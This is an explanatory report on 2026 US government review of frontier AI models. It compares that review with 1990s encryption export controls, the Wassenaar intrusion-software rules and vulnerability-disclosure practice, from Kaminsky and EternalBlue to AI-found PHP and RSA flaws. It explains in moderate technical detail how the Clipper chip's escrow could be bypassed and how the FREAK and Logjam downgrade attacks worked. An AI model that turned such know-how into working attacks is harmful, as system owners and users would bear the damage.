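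Excluding open-weight models leaves a serious gap in protecting shared infrastructure. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so checking it beforehand would matter more than checking a model that stays on its developer's servers. A voluntary check could not close the gap for models from Chinese developers, but it could cover American developers willing to take part.

### Is it licensing in all but name?

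The review is not a licensing requirement, which would forbid release unless an authority permitted it. The order would not have made it illegal for OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Developers had also agreed to government testing before anyone threatened them with export controls. In early May the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

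Critics argue that the system's legal form hides how it works. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, points to the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, the limits on GPT-5.6 and the secret framework. No single step creates a licensing regime, he writes, but together they let the government decide what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public may use them. He also argues that the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatens every other developer. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he objects to a president acting without clear authority from Congress.

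People with quite different politics describe the review process in similar terms. Roytburg and Nolan reported that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an "informal" licensing regime "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also calls the arrangement de facto licensing, and fears it will be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that companies have no room to refuse once the White House decides a model is a national security risk.

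Their agreement does not prove the point, since they are all interpreting the same few events. The best evidence would be a case in which a developer refused a review. The closest case is Fable 5, which the government says Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw before the export-control order. That dispute concerned a model already on sale with a reported hole in its safeguards, so it does not show that the government would punish a company merely for skipping a review. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, came close to saying it would when he told Congress in July about the "tools" the government could use if companies skipped the review.

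Kessler's remark is hard to reconcile with the White House's statement, two weeks into the same summer's first limited release, that decisions rest entirely with the companies. A company can legally refuse, but it has to expect that it could suddenly lose its foreign customers if it does. It may also risk losing government business, because the government is a large customer for many developers. For a company with one of the most capable closed models, the GPT-5.6 review worked much like a temporary licence, because officials influenced who could use the model and OpenAI waited for their agreement before selling it to everyone else.

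The claim of a *lasting* licensing system is less certain because it rests mainly on events in June and July, when agencies were improvising because the framework did not exist. If later developers can decline a review and launch without consequences, the administration's description will prove accurate. Secrecy makes this hard for outsiders to check and leaves developers without some protections that a real licensing law could give them, such as published criteria, a decision deadline and a right of appeal.

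Other critics say the review is too weak. Just Security calls the government benchmark a sturdy foundation but argues that the administration undermined it by refusing to make the review binding. The June events support both complaints. Officials could put heavy pressure on OpenAI without publishing a reason, but they had no agreed power to require a particular safeguard from a developer willing to resist. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces". Officials therefore have the most influence over American companies that already talk to them, and almost none over Moonshot.

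## What happened when governments controlled encryption and hacking tools?

The United States restricted exports of encryption in the 1990s, and in 2013 a group of countries agreed to control tools for breaking into computers. Officials wanted to keep these technologies from enemies, but honest users needed them too. In both cases, officials narrowed the controls after years of objections from the people who build and repair software.

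### Encryption as a munition

Until the end of 1996, American law treated encryption as a munition, under the same trade rules as rocket launchers, as Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. Companies could sell encryption of any strength at home. To export it, even by putting a free program on the internet, they needed a State Department licence, and the government would not license encryption it could not break.

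Export rules limited the length of keys, the secret numbers that lock and unlock messages. A longer key takes more work to break. The limit was 512 bits for the methods that browsers and websites use to agree on a key. According to Blaze, the threat of prosecution discouraged companies from building strong encryption into their products and standards, just as engineers were laying the foundations of the web.

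The American government had a serious reason to control encryption exports. Its intelligence agencies read foreign communications, and a State Department official told the courts that encryption could hide the messages of foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers. An agency that can read ordinary traffic may also discover threats it did not know to look for. But officials made licensing decisions largely on the advice of the NSA, whose evidence outsiders could not examine. Judges almost never reviewed these decisions, and exporters could rarely get into court without claiming a constitutional violation, according to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy But Not* (1999).

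Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email that spread around the world in the early 1990s. He became the target of a criminal investigation for publishing encryption software on the internet, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. A conviction might have deterred other programmers, but it could not have recalled the copies of PGP already abroad.

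### Bernstein's challenge

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle that took up less than four printed pages. He meant it partly as a political argument. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn data into a digital fingerprint, and Snuffle could turn any suitable hash function into an encryption tool.

When Bernstein asked, the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish his program, his instructions in English and his academic paper. In June 1995, after he had sued, the department said for the first time that the rules did not restrict the paper.

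President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department in December 1996, but exporters still needed licences. Officials could refuse a licence if an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could appeal within the department, but not to a court. Under the new rules, Bernstein could export his code in a printed book without a licence, but not on a floppy disk.

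In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 that this system violated the right to free speech. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It objected that the system lacked clear criteria, firm deadlines and review by a judge. The dissenting judge, T.G. Nelson, answered that most people want encryption code for what it does, not to read it. That is true of most software, and the majority accepted that much software is not expressive, but other people's programs did not justify giving officials unlimited discretion over what Bernstein published.

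The opinion also cites evidence that the licensing system silenced its critics. In 1996 the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, reported that companies felt "at the mercy of the export control regulators" and had reason to hide their dissatisfaction. AI developers under government review in 2026 had a similar incentive to hide any dissatisfaction.

The ruling did not become a lasting precedent. The court withdrew the opinion later in 1999, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges had reheard the case.

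### The Clipper chip

The government also tried to offer strong encryption that it could still read. In 1992 AT&T announced a device for encrypting telephone calls. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and persuaded the company to replace the device's encryption with Clipper, a chip that the NSA had designed. They announced Clipper in April 1993. Companies could export products that contained the chip, but the government would hold a copy of each chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow.

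Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T, describes how a call worked:

1. The two chips used a temporary 80-bit session key to encrypt the call.
2. The sending chip encrypted the session key with its own permanent key. It put the result into a 128-bit field with its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a number for detecting changes. It then encrypted the whole field with a key common to all the chips.
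3. The receiving chip verified the checksum and refused to decrypt the call if it was wrong.
4. Police with a wiretap could open the field, read the serial number and ask two escrow agencies for their shares of the chip's permanent key. With both shares they could recover the session key and listen to the call.

The weak point was the third step. The receiving chip did not have the sender's permanent key, so it could not verify that the field contained the real session key. It could check only the checksum, which had 2^16 = 65,536 possible values. A random field would pass about once in 65,536 tries. The chance of finding one that passes within *n* tries is 1 − (1 − 1/65,536)^*n*, which reaches 50 percent at about 45,000 tries.

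Users could have their own chip test random fields until it accepted one, then send that field with the call. The other person's chip would decrypt the call as usual, but police who opened the field would find nonsense. Designers could not simply lengthen the checksum to fix this, because the serial number, encrypted key and checksum already filled the field's 128 bits.

NIST (1994) replied that the scheme was voluntary and still met its basic objective of secure communication with access for lawful wiretaps. The flaw didn't help outside eavesdroppers, but it let people use the government's strong encryption while avoiding the access that escrow was meant to provide. Because the system was voluntary, criminals could also use something else. Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed even without the flaw, because thieves would have wanted the key database and because Clipper required a special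 chip when software could encrypt messages almost for free.

The NSA designed Clipper in secret and kept the cipher classified. But it gave Blaze, an outsider, a card containing a related chip and permission to publish his results. He experimented with the card and found the flaw, which the designers had either missed or accepted. Independent researchers have no comparable chance to test the unpublished framework for reviewing AI models.

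### What the agencies lost

By the end of the 1990s the government had given up on key escrow and let companies export mass-market products with strong encryption without a special licence. Blaze later used the official wiretap report to see how much this had hurt the police. Investigators came across encryption in six of the 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. They had adapted, often by getting unencrypted messages from a computer or phone.

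This is good evidence about criminal wiretaps at the time, but it predates the widespread use of encrypted messaging apps. It also does not measure the loss of foreign intelligence, which the export controls were mainly meant to prevent. Blaze accepts that encryption is very effective against bulk interception, so intelligence agencies probably lost more than the police did, though the secrecy of their work makes it hard to judge how much. The controls may have kept some foreign messages readable for several years, but they did not stop foreigners from downloading PGP.

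### Weak keys that outlived the rules

The controls did their best-documented harm long after the government relaxed them. The designers of the protocols that secure web connections had complied with the export rules by including "export-grade" options with keys of at most 512 bits. Many maintainers kept these options after 2000 so old software could still connect. By 2015 an attacker with ordinary computers could break such a key in several hours.

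Researchers announced the FREAK attack on 3 March 2015. An attacker who controls part of the network between a browser and a website changes the browser's opening message so that it requests export-grade encryption. The website replies with a 512-bit key. A bug made many browsers, including Safari and Internet Explorer, accept this key even though they had not requested it. Once the attacker breaks the key, he can read and alter traffic between the browser and the site. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) describes the export options as "weak by design".

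Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet every day to find out how many secure web servers still accepted export-grade keys:

| Servers | 3 March 2015 | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| With certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| All secure web servers | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| At the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% |

The websites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission were among those still accepting export-grade keys on 10 March. The attack needed a vulnerable browser as well as a vulnerable server, so these numbers overstate the share of connections at risk, and they don't measure how many attacks took place.

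A second attack, Logjam, exploited the Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret over a line that others can read. Both computers use the same large prime number *p* and another number *g*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder of *g*^*a* after division by *p*. The other does the same with its own secret number *b*. Each can then compute the remainder of *g*^(*ab*), which becomes their shared secret. An eavesdropper has to work out *a* or *b* from the numbers sent, which is extremely hard if *p* is large enough.

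Most of that work depends only on *p*, as Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues explain in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. They spent about a week on calculations for one 512-bit prime, and could then break each connection that used it in about a minute. Two primes accounted for 92 percent of the vulnerable sites. Logjam also worked without a browser bug, because the protocol did not make the server sign a statement of which type of encryption it had chosen. An attacker could therefore pass off the weak prime as a normal one. The flaw affected 8.4 percent of the million most popular secure sites. Among servers with trusted certificates, the paper gives 3.4 percent in one place and 4.9 percent in another.

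The export rules were one of several causes of FREAK and Logjam. Programmers also made mistakes, and maintainers could have removed the weak options years earlier. The most common weak prime came with a version of the Apache web server from 2005, five years after the rules had changed. But without the rules, protocol designers would have had no reason to include deliberately weak options. The rules were aimed at foreigners, but they put Americans at risk too because everyone shared the software that contained those options.

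### Tools for breaking in

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2015) that coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. They add items to a common list by consensus, and each state then writes its own rules. Russia is a member but China is not. In December 2013 the group added controls related to "intrusion software" in response to sales of spyware to repressive governments. In a joint submission, *Recommendations for the Implementation of the 2013 Wassenaar Arrangement Changes* (Anderson, 2014), human-rights organisations including Access Now and Reporters Without Borders welcomed American action against such sales.

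Intrusion software is, roughly, software that evades a computer's defences to take or change data, or to make a program follow an outsider's instructions. The states listed the products used to create, deliver and control such software, and the technology needed to develop it, but not the software itself. They meant to reach companies that sell spyware. But a security researcher's exploit also fits the definition, and an explanation of how to write one could count as the listed technology.

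BIS, the US export-control bureau, published its draft rules in May 2015. According to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, and BIS would normally have refused one for products with zero-day exploit capabilities. BIS also interpreted the listed technology to include proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

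If a Google engineer in California received an exploit for a flaw in Chrome, sending the technical details to a colleague in Zurich who could help repair it could have required a licence. Discussing them with an Indian colleague at the next desk could have required one too, because that would be a deemed export. Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, said the company would need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, to cover its emails, bug reports and some conversations. They argued that nobody should ever need a licence to report a flaw to the people who can fix it. BIS had said it would not control information about a vulnerability and its causes, but Google's lawyers doubted that the wording guaranteed this.

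Google had a commercial interest in lighter rules, but supporters of spyware controls also criticized the draft. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) said that the controls were not meant to cover exploits, but that the American text did not clearly protect research. The digital-rights group EFF (2015) pointed out that Britain had implemented the same agreement without restricting exploits or vulnerability reports.

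There was already some evidence of harm abroad. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard stopped sponsoring Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in Japan where researchers demonstrate attacks on phones. Threatpost reported that the company blamed Japan's version of the Wassenaar rules. Hewlett-Packard had spent more than $1 million studying the rules, according to SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*. The organiser planned to hold the contest anyway and looked for another sponsor. If lawyers at a large company could not find a safe way to take part, an independent researcher would have had little chance of finding one.

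### The second attempt

The 2015 draft did much less damage in the United States because BIS asked for comments before putting it into force. The law did not require this, since export controls count as a military and foreign affairs function. BIS also asked whether the rule would harm legitimate research. It received almost 300 comments, dropped the draft and went back to the other Wassenaar states to renegotiate. In June 2026, BIS restricted Anthropic's models without asking for comments beforehand.

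In December 2017, the Wassenaar states agreed to narrow the entry for tools to those that command and control intrusion software. They also agreed to exempt technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and products that only deliver basic software updates.

BIS issued new rules in October 2021 and put them into force in March 2022. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) sets out a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send the controlled tools to most countries without applying for a licence. The main limits are:

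- Countries: the exception does not cover the few countries under the strictest American controls, such as Iran and North Korea.
- Governments: it does not cover most government users in a longer list of countries that includes China and Russia, or people acting for those governments.
- Private users: in some of those countries it covers private users only in certain cases, for example if they are banks or hospitals, or if the exporter is disclosing a vulnerability.
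- Purpose: it does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission.

This time BIS received 12 comments. It expected about 170 extra licence applications a year from all companies combined (Federal Register, 2022), far fewer than Google alone had predicted under the earlier draft. One company still complained that researchers would have to find out whether foreign colleagues worked for a government before talking to them. BIS kept the requirement because foreign governments could otherwise get the tools through an intermediary. That is a reasonable argument, though the requirement also burdens honest researchers.

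BIS estimated how much paperwork the rule would cause but not how much spyware it would keep from repressive governments, so its benefit is uncertain. The rule cannot stop sellers in other countries from exporting their own products, and it does not cover published software. It does show that officials can write a control that mostly avoids restricting defenders, if they let defenders read the draft. But the United States took more than eight years to get from the 2013 agreement to a working rule, and open-weight AI models now catch up with the best closed ones on cyber tasks in well under a year.

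### Where AI models differ

A hosted AI model is easier to control than PGP was. Its users never hold a copy, so the developer can withdraw the model and later restore it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. Officials can undo most of a mistake with a hosted model within days, whereas a third of trusted web servers still supported export-grade encryption about fifteen years after the rules changed. After a withdrawal, though, people keep the exploits and patches the model has already written for them.

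A developer also sees how people use a hosted model. The American rule on intrusion tools makes an exporter judge before a sale whether the customer will attack somebody, and the exporter may never learn whether it judged correctly. An AI developer that detects an attack can close that customer's account. It can therefore restrict a hosted model much more narrowly than the government restricted encryption, without cutting off everyone in a country.

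Open-weight models are closer to PGP, so a government that wanted to control them would have to act before publication. The United States did this for encryption in the 1990s by removing the usual exemption for publicly available software and treating a post on the internet as an export. If it tried the same with model weights, developers would probably object on free-speech grounds, as Bernstein did, but their case would be harder to make. The judges who sided with him relied on the fact that people write source code for other people to read, and took no position on compiled code, which only computers use. Model weights are billions of numbers that no one can read as a text, although researchers do study them.

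## Who has decided what to do with dangerous software flaws?

For most of the internet's history, whoever found a dangerous flaw decided whom to tell and when. Researchers and companies developed customs for deciding this together, and the US government later set up its own process for flaws its agencies find. All these arrangements rely on a limited group of people keeping the flaw secret until a fix is ready. In the autumn of 2026, AI models strained these customs by finding the same flaws for several teams at once.

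### Kaminsky's secret

In early 2008 Dan Kaminsky, an American security researcher, discovered a way to make the servers that look up internet addresses accept false answers. The flaw was in the design of the domain name system, so competing companies' products shared it. Kaminsky told Paul Vixie, an engineer who had long worked on the most widely used domain name software, and a few others. On 31 March sixteen people, whom no authority had appointed, met at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle to agree on a repair.

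They decided that all the main vendors would release patches on the same day, since one company's patch could have shown attackers how to target another's customers. They also chose a general repair that made it much harder to get false answers accepted but didn't reveal exactly what Kaminsky had found. The patches came out on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate publicly about the flaw until he presented it on 6 August.

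Some researchers doubted that he had found anything new, so he explained the flaw privately to a few of them. On 21 July Thomas Dullien, a researcher who had not been told, published a nearly correct guess. The security company Matasano, where one of the briefed doubters worked, then posted the details by mistake. Attack code was public within days.

The details had stayed secret for more than three months before the patches and for 13 days after them. Kaminsky ran a web page where people could test their servers. In the first days, 86 percent of the tests found a vulnerable server, and about two weeks later 52 percent did. People who run such a test probably patch sooner than others, so the true share was likely higher. The patches were also only a partial fix. A fuller one, which adds cryptographic signatures to the servers' answers, depends on each network adopting it, and many still have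 not.

### Deadlines and go-betweens

Kaminsky's group carried out an unusually large coordinated disclosure, warning vendors first and the public later. Researchers adopted this practice after trying two others. Some published all the details immediately, which forced vendors to act but left users exposed. Others told only the vendor, and some vendors then did nothing for years. Warning the vendor privately and setting a deadline for publication gives it time to write a patch and a reason to do so.

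The finder usually sets the deadline, and deadlines vary. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, gives vendors 90 days to release a patch. If a vendor meets that deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. Anthropic's 135-day limit is somewhat longer.

The coordination centre CERT/CC dates from 1988, when a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disabled much of the early internet. It acts as a go-between when a finder cannot reach a vendor or when one flaw affects many vendors, and it published the notice of Kaminsky's flaw on 8 July 2008. By default, it publishes flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair means changing an established standard.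 The second exception matters for shared infrastructure because changing an internet protocol takes longer than 45 days.

CERT/CC cannot order anyone to write a patch or keep a flaw secret. Its influence comes from its reputation and its practice of eventually publishing flaws. China has replaced part of this custom with law. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. In the Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand*, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso (2023) found that the ministry shares these reports with bodies connected to China's intelligence services. Mandatory reporting to a government can therefore inform attackers as well as defenders.

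### When a government finds the flaw

American agencies look for flaws too, and some want to use what they find. Through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), the government decides whether to tell the vendor about a flaw or keep it for spying, law enforcement or military operations. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome. The government drew up the process in 2010 and kept it secret for years. The White House published a full charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, in November 2017.

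Ten departments and agencies sit on the Equities Review Board: the budget office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department's delegation and also runs the secretariat. A White House cybersecurity official directs the process, which has these steps:

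1. An agency finds or acquires a flaw that is new and not publicly known. It submits the flaw to the secretariat and recommends either disclosing it or restricting knowledge of it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. An agency with a stake in the matter has five business days to agree or object.
4. If agencies disagree, their experts meet within seven business days to look for a compromise.
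5. The board, which meets monthly, tries to reach consensus and otherwise votes. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the government aims to tell the vendor within seven business days. If it is to restrict, the board looks at the flaw again every year.

The board weighs four groups of criteria. The first covers defence: how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether the vendor would fix it and users would install the fix. The second covers the flaw's value for intelligence, police work or military operations, and whether the agencies could get the same result another way. The other two cover the government's relations with industry and with other countries. The charter gives none of these criteria a fixed weight. The board can also choose an option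 between the two main ones, such as warning allies in secret or telling users how to protect themselves without describing the flaw.

The exceptions could be large. An agreement with a foreign government or a private company can limit what the US government may disclose, so a contractor that sells a flaw can make secrecy a condition of the sale. Flaws involved in sensitive operations can also be exempt. An agency reports these to the board's chair and tells the other members only how many it has. The details of these exceptions are in a classified annex.

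Few figures are public. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. Readers can't tell from that percentage how dangerous the rest were or how long the agency had used a flaw before disclosing it. Congress later required an annual count. The first one made public, for the 2023 fiscal year, listed 39 disclosed flaws. The board had restricted ten of those in earlier years and then reconsidered them, so repeat reviews sometimes change a decision. The government did not publish how many flaws it withheld.

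### EternalBlue

The best-known flaw that the NSA kept secret was in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files over a network. The agency called its exploit EternalBlue and used it for more than five years, according to former officials quoted in the Washington Post's *NSA officials worried about the day its potent hacking tool would get loose* (Nakashima and Timberg, 2017). They said that the intelligence it produced was exceptional, and that officials had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft.

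In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. The agency then warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, one of the stolen tools. On 12 May someone released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer, encrypting files and demanding payment. It reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. According to the National Audit Office, it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The health department later put the cost to the service at £92 million. Estimates of worldwide damage ran as high as $4 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June a second program, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue and did even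 more damage.

Users had 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry, so the NSA's secrecy was only one cause of the damage. Many hospitals had been slow to update, and some machines ran versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. But if the NSA had disclosed the flaw years earlier, far fewer machines would have been unpatched by 2017. The agency told Microsoft about the flaw only after losing control of the tool that exploited it. The government has not said publicly whether the flaw went before the board.

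An agency can also lose control of an exploit by using it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group linked to China had used variants of other NSA tools more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group had probably rebuilt the tools after watching an NSA attack.

### How long a flaw stays secret

The case for keeping a flaw secret is stronger if nobody else is likely to find it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart (2017) of the research organisation RAND measured this in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. They obtained records of about 200 exploits for zero-days from a private group that developed them between 2002 and 2016, and checked when, if ever, somebody else had made each flaw public. On average, the flaws stayed out of public view for 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine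 and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found about 5.7 percent of the flaws in the collection.

*Taking Stock*, a study from the same year by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, gave a higher figure. It examined more than 4,000 flaws in browsers, phones and open-source software, and estimated that a second person independently finds between 15 and 20 percent of them within a year. RAND's sample came from specialists who sold access to hard-to-find flaws, whereas *Taking Stock* counted flaws that people had reported to vendors. Intelligence agencies prefer hard-to-find flaws, so RAND's rate probably fitted their stockpiles better at the time.

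The table shows how much the rate matters, if it stays constant from year to year. The 50 percent rate is invented.

| Chance per year that someone else finds the flaw | Within 71 days | Within 1 year | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 1% | 6% | 25% |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues' upper figure) | 4% | 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 13% | 50% | 97% |

At RAND's rate, an agency that kept a flaw secret for five years had a fair chance of being the only one to know about it, but at 50 percent, someone else would almost certainly know too. Maintainers of the programming language PHP needed 71 days in 2026 to repair two critical flaws after a researcher reported them.

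### The PHP flaws

PHP runs on roughly 70 percent of websites. In 2024, while fixing an issue found by an outside audit, one of its developers noticed signs of a problem in how the language manages memory. Nobody could show that an attacker could use it. Every proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking older software, and the small security team, which decided by consensus, could not choose between them. The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays several of the language's developers, later called the resulting delay "a structural failure".

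AI models made the problem look more urgent. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) explains that the Foundation got PHP into Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to the company's restricted security models. The security company Calif started an audit under the programme on 30 July. On 11 August one of its researchers reported that the 2024 problem let a stranger take control of a server. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), and on 24 August the security company Wiz reported further ways to attack the flaw.

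At RAND's rate, the chance of anyone else finding the flaw during those 71 days would have been about 1 percent. One famous case cannot establish a new rate, and these teams were all examining PHP at the same time with similar tools. But AI-driven discovery tends to work that way, and organisations that run comparable models on the same important code are likely to find the same flaws. RAND's averages describe people who searched separately and by hand, so an agency should no longer rely on them for widely used software.

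The PHP maintainers, working with the finders, planned to release the fix on 22 October. PHP publishes source code, but most people get the language from distributors such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, which needed time to package the fix. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud companies that the maintainers had no direct contact with. Firewall companies also got early notice so they could protect sites that patched late. Nearly 100 vendors eventually knew, compared with the sixteen people in Kaminsky's first meeting.

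Someone was already trying to attack the flaws on 17 October, Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported. The secret broke in public three days later:

- 20 October, about 15:00 UTC: the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online, with a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score. No technical details leaked at this point. The maintainers moved the release forward by a day, but not to that evening, because many users would have had no easy way to update (Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*).
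- 20 October, about 20:00 UTC: Calif published a video of its attack by mistake. It deleted the video, but copies spread and helped others who were trying to build their own.
- 21 October, 07:41 UTC: Chainguard, a company that distributes secured software, published versions of PHP containing the fix, more than six hours before everyone else. Attackers could study them while most users still had nothing to install.

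Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision, writing that other security companies had confirmed attacks and that the customs of coordinated disclosure allow an early release in that case. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that people had only been probing and nobody had confirmed a working attack. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, sides with Adermann, arguing that someone is always probing, so no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it.

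Lorenc's other argument is better. On 16 October, after one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP, the company found the flaw itself in one night, using an AI model and a basic prompt. Anyone who saw the rumours on 20 October and had a comparable model could have tried the same. This was a good reason to speed up the whole release, but it didn't justify one distributor going first, since its early release helped its own users and left everyone else worse off.

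On the day of the release, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution. Decoy servers recorded successful attacks on 24 October, and two days later CISA listed both flaws as exploited. Constantin (2026) also reported in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* that, according to the security company Dream, attackers had taken over 25 servers. Whittaker (2026) concluded in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The low number of known victims can't answer that question, because the precautions may have kept the number low. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Cisco's security researchers estimated about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a patch, which would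 leave them open to attack after the emergency.

The maintainers chose the date, and they and two companies chose most of those who were told early. One distributor overrode the plan. Governments warned the public and set deadlines for their own agencies, much as they might have done in 2008. OpenAI's role was new. It supplied the model, reported the flaw and helped decide whom to warn.

### Weaknesses in encryption

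RSA is a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. In early November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with human cryptographers, had made it easier to forge RSA signatures and break RSA keys when the keys are 1,024 bits long. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure against these methods.

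Here the AI's developer was also the finder, and it announced the results itself. Publication was fairly easy to justify because the remedy, a longer key, had been available for years. The American standards institute NIST had told federal agencies to stop signing with 1,024-bit keys after 2013. Secrecy would have protected mainly those who had ignored that advice, and only until someone else found the same methods.

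A month later, two other developers had to decide how to handle weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption now in use. OpenAI and Anthropic had separately discovered them while testing unreleased models. They told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum encryption, which rests on different mathematics and is meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies confirmed their part on 5 December. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that they would not publish their methods.

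Coordinated disclosure relies on a patch being ready soon. No patch can repair a mathematical weakness in an encryption method, and replacing the method across the internet takes years. The two companies, which can move faster than most, expect to finish converting their own systems by mid-2027. Publishing the details after 90 days would therefore expose nearly everyone, but saying nothing would give people no reason to start converting. The developers and the government settled on a public warning that left out how the attack works.

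That choice let a small group control what others knew. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from the NSA. Rumours had spread before the warning. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that on 30 November Germany's federal cybersecurity office said its experts were "intensively reviewing" claims that somebody had broken 2,048-bit RSA. It was unclear whether those claims were related to the two companies' discovery. As a spy agency, the NSA could have gained from saying nothing, but in this case it issued a warning. However, two companies had found the weaknesses independently, so a long silence would have been risky.

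### From one flaw to a tool that finds thousands

Someone who finds a flaw can tell which product contains it, roughly how many people use that product and who can repair it. The VEP's criteria all depend on this knowledge. Someone deciding whether to release an AI model has to answer the same questions about flaws that nobody has found yet, in software whose maintainers do not know they are affected. The model's developer cannot list the vendors to invite to a meeting, as Kaminsky could, because the list would include almost everyone who writes software.

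There are also too many flaws to judge case by case. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, about 130 times as many as the US government disclosed through the VEP in the 2023 fiscal year. Lorenc wrote that Chainguard was handling hundreds of disclosures a day. The NSA has used Claude Mythos Preview since the spring, and any new flaw it finds that way should normally go to the board, where ten departments and agencies may each want a say. The clearinghouse in Executive Order 14409 is supposed to sort reports from companies, but the board still decides what to do with flaws the government finds itself. To handle thousands of flaws, the board would need general rules, such as disclosing by default any flaw that a commercially available model can find, since others will probably find it soon.

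Each time a developer gives more people access to a model or publishes a stronger one, it also shortens the time that maintainers can safely spend on repairs already under way. The PHP maintainers, for example, controlled their release date but not how many people had a model that could find the flaw in one night. The developer usually cannot know which repairs are affected, because the maintainers are keeping them secret. A disclosure deadline set for human researchers, such as 90 or 135 days, may therefore be too long for the most serious flaws, even though many maintainers already find it too short.

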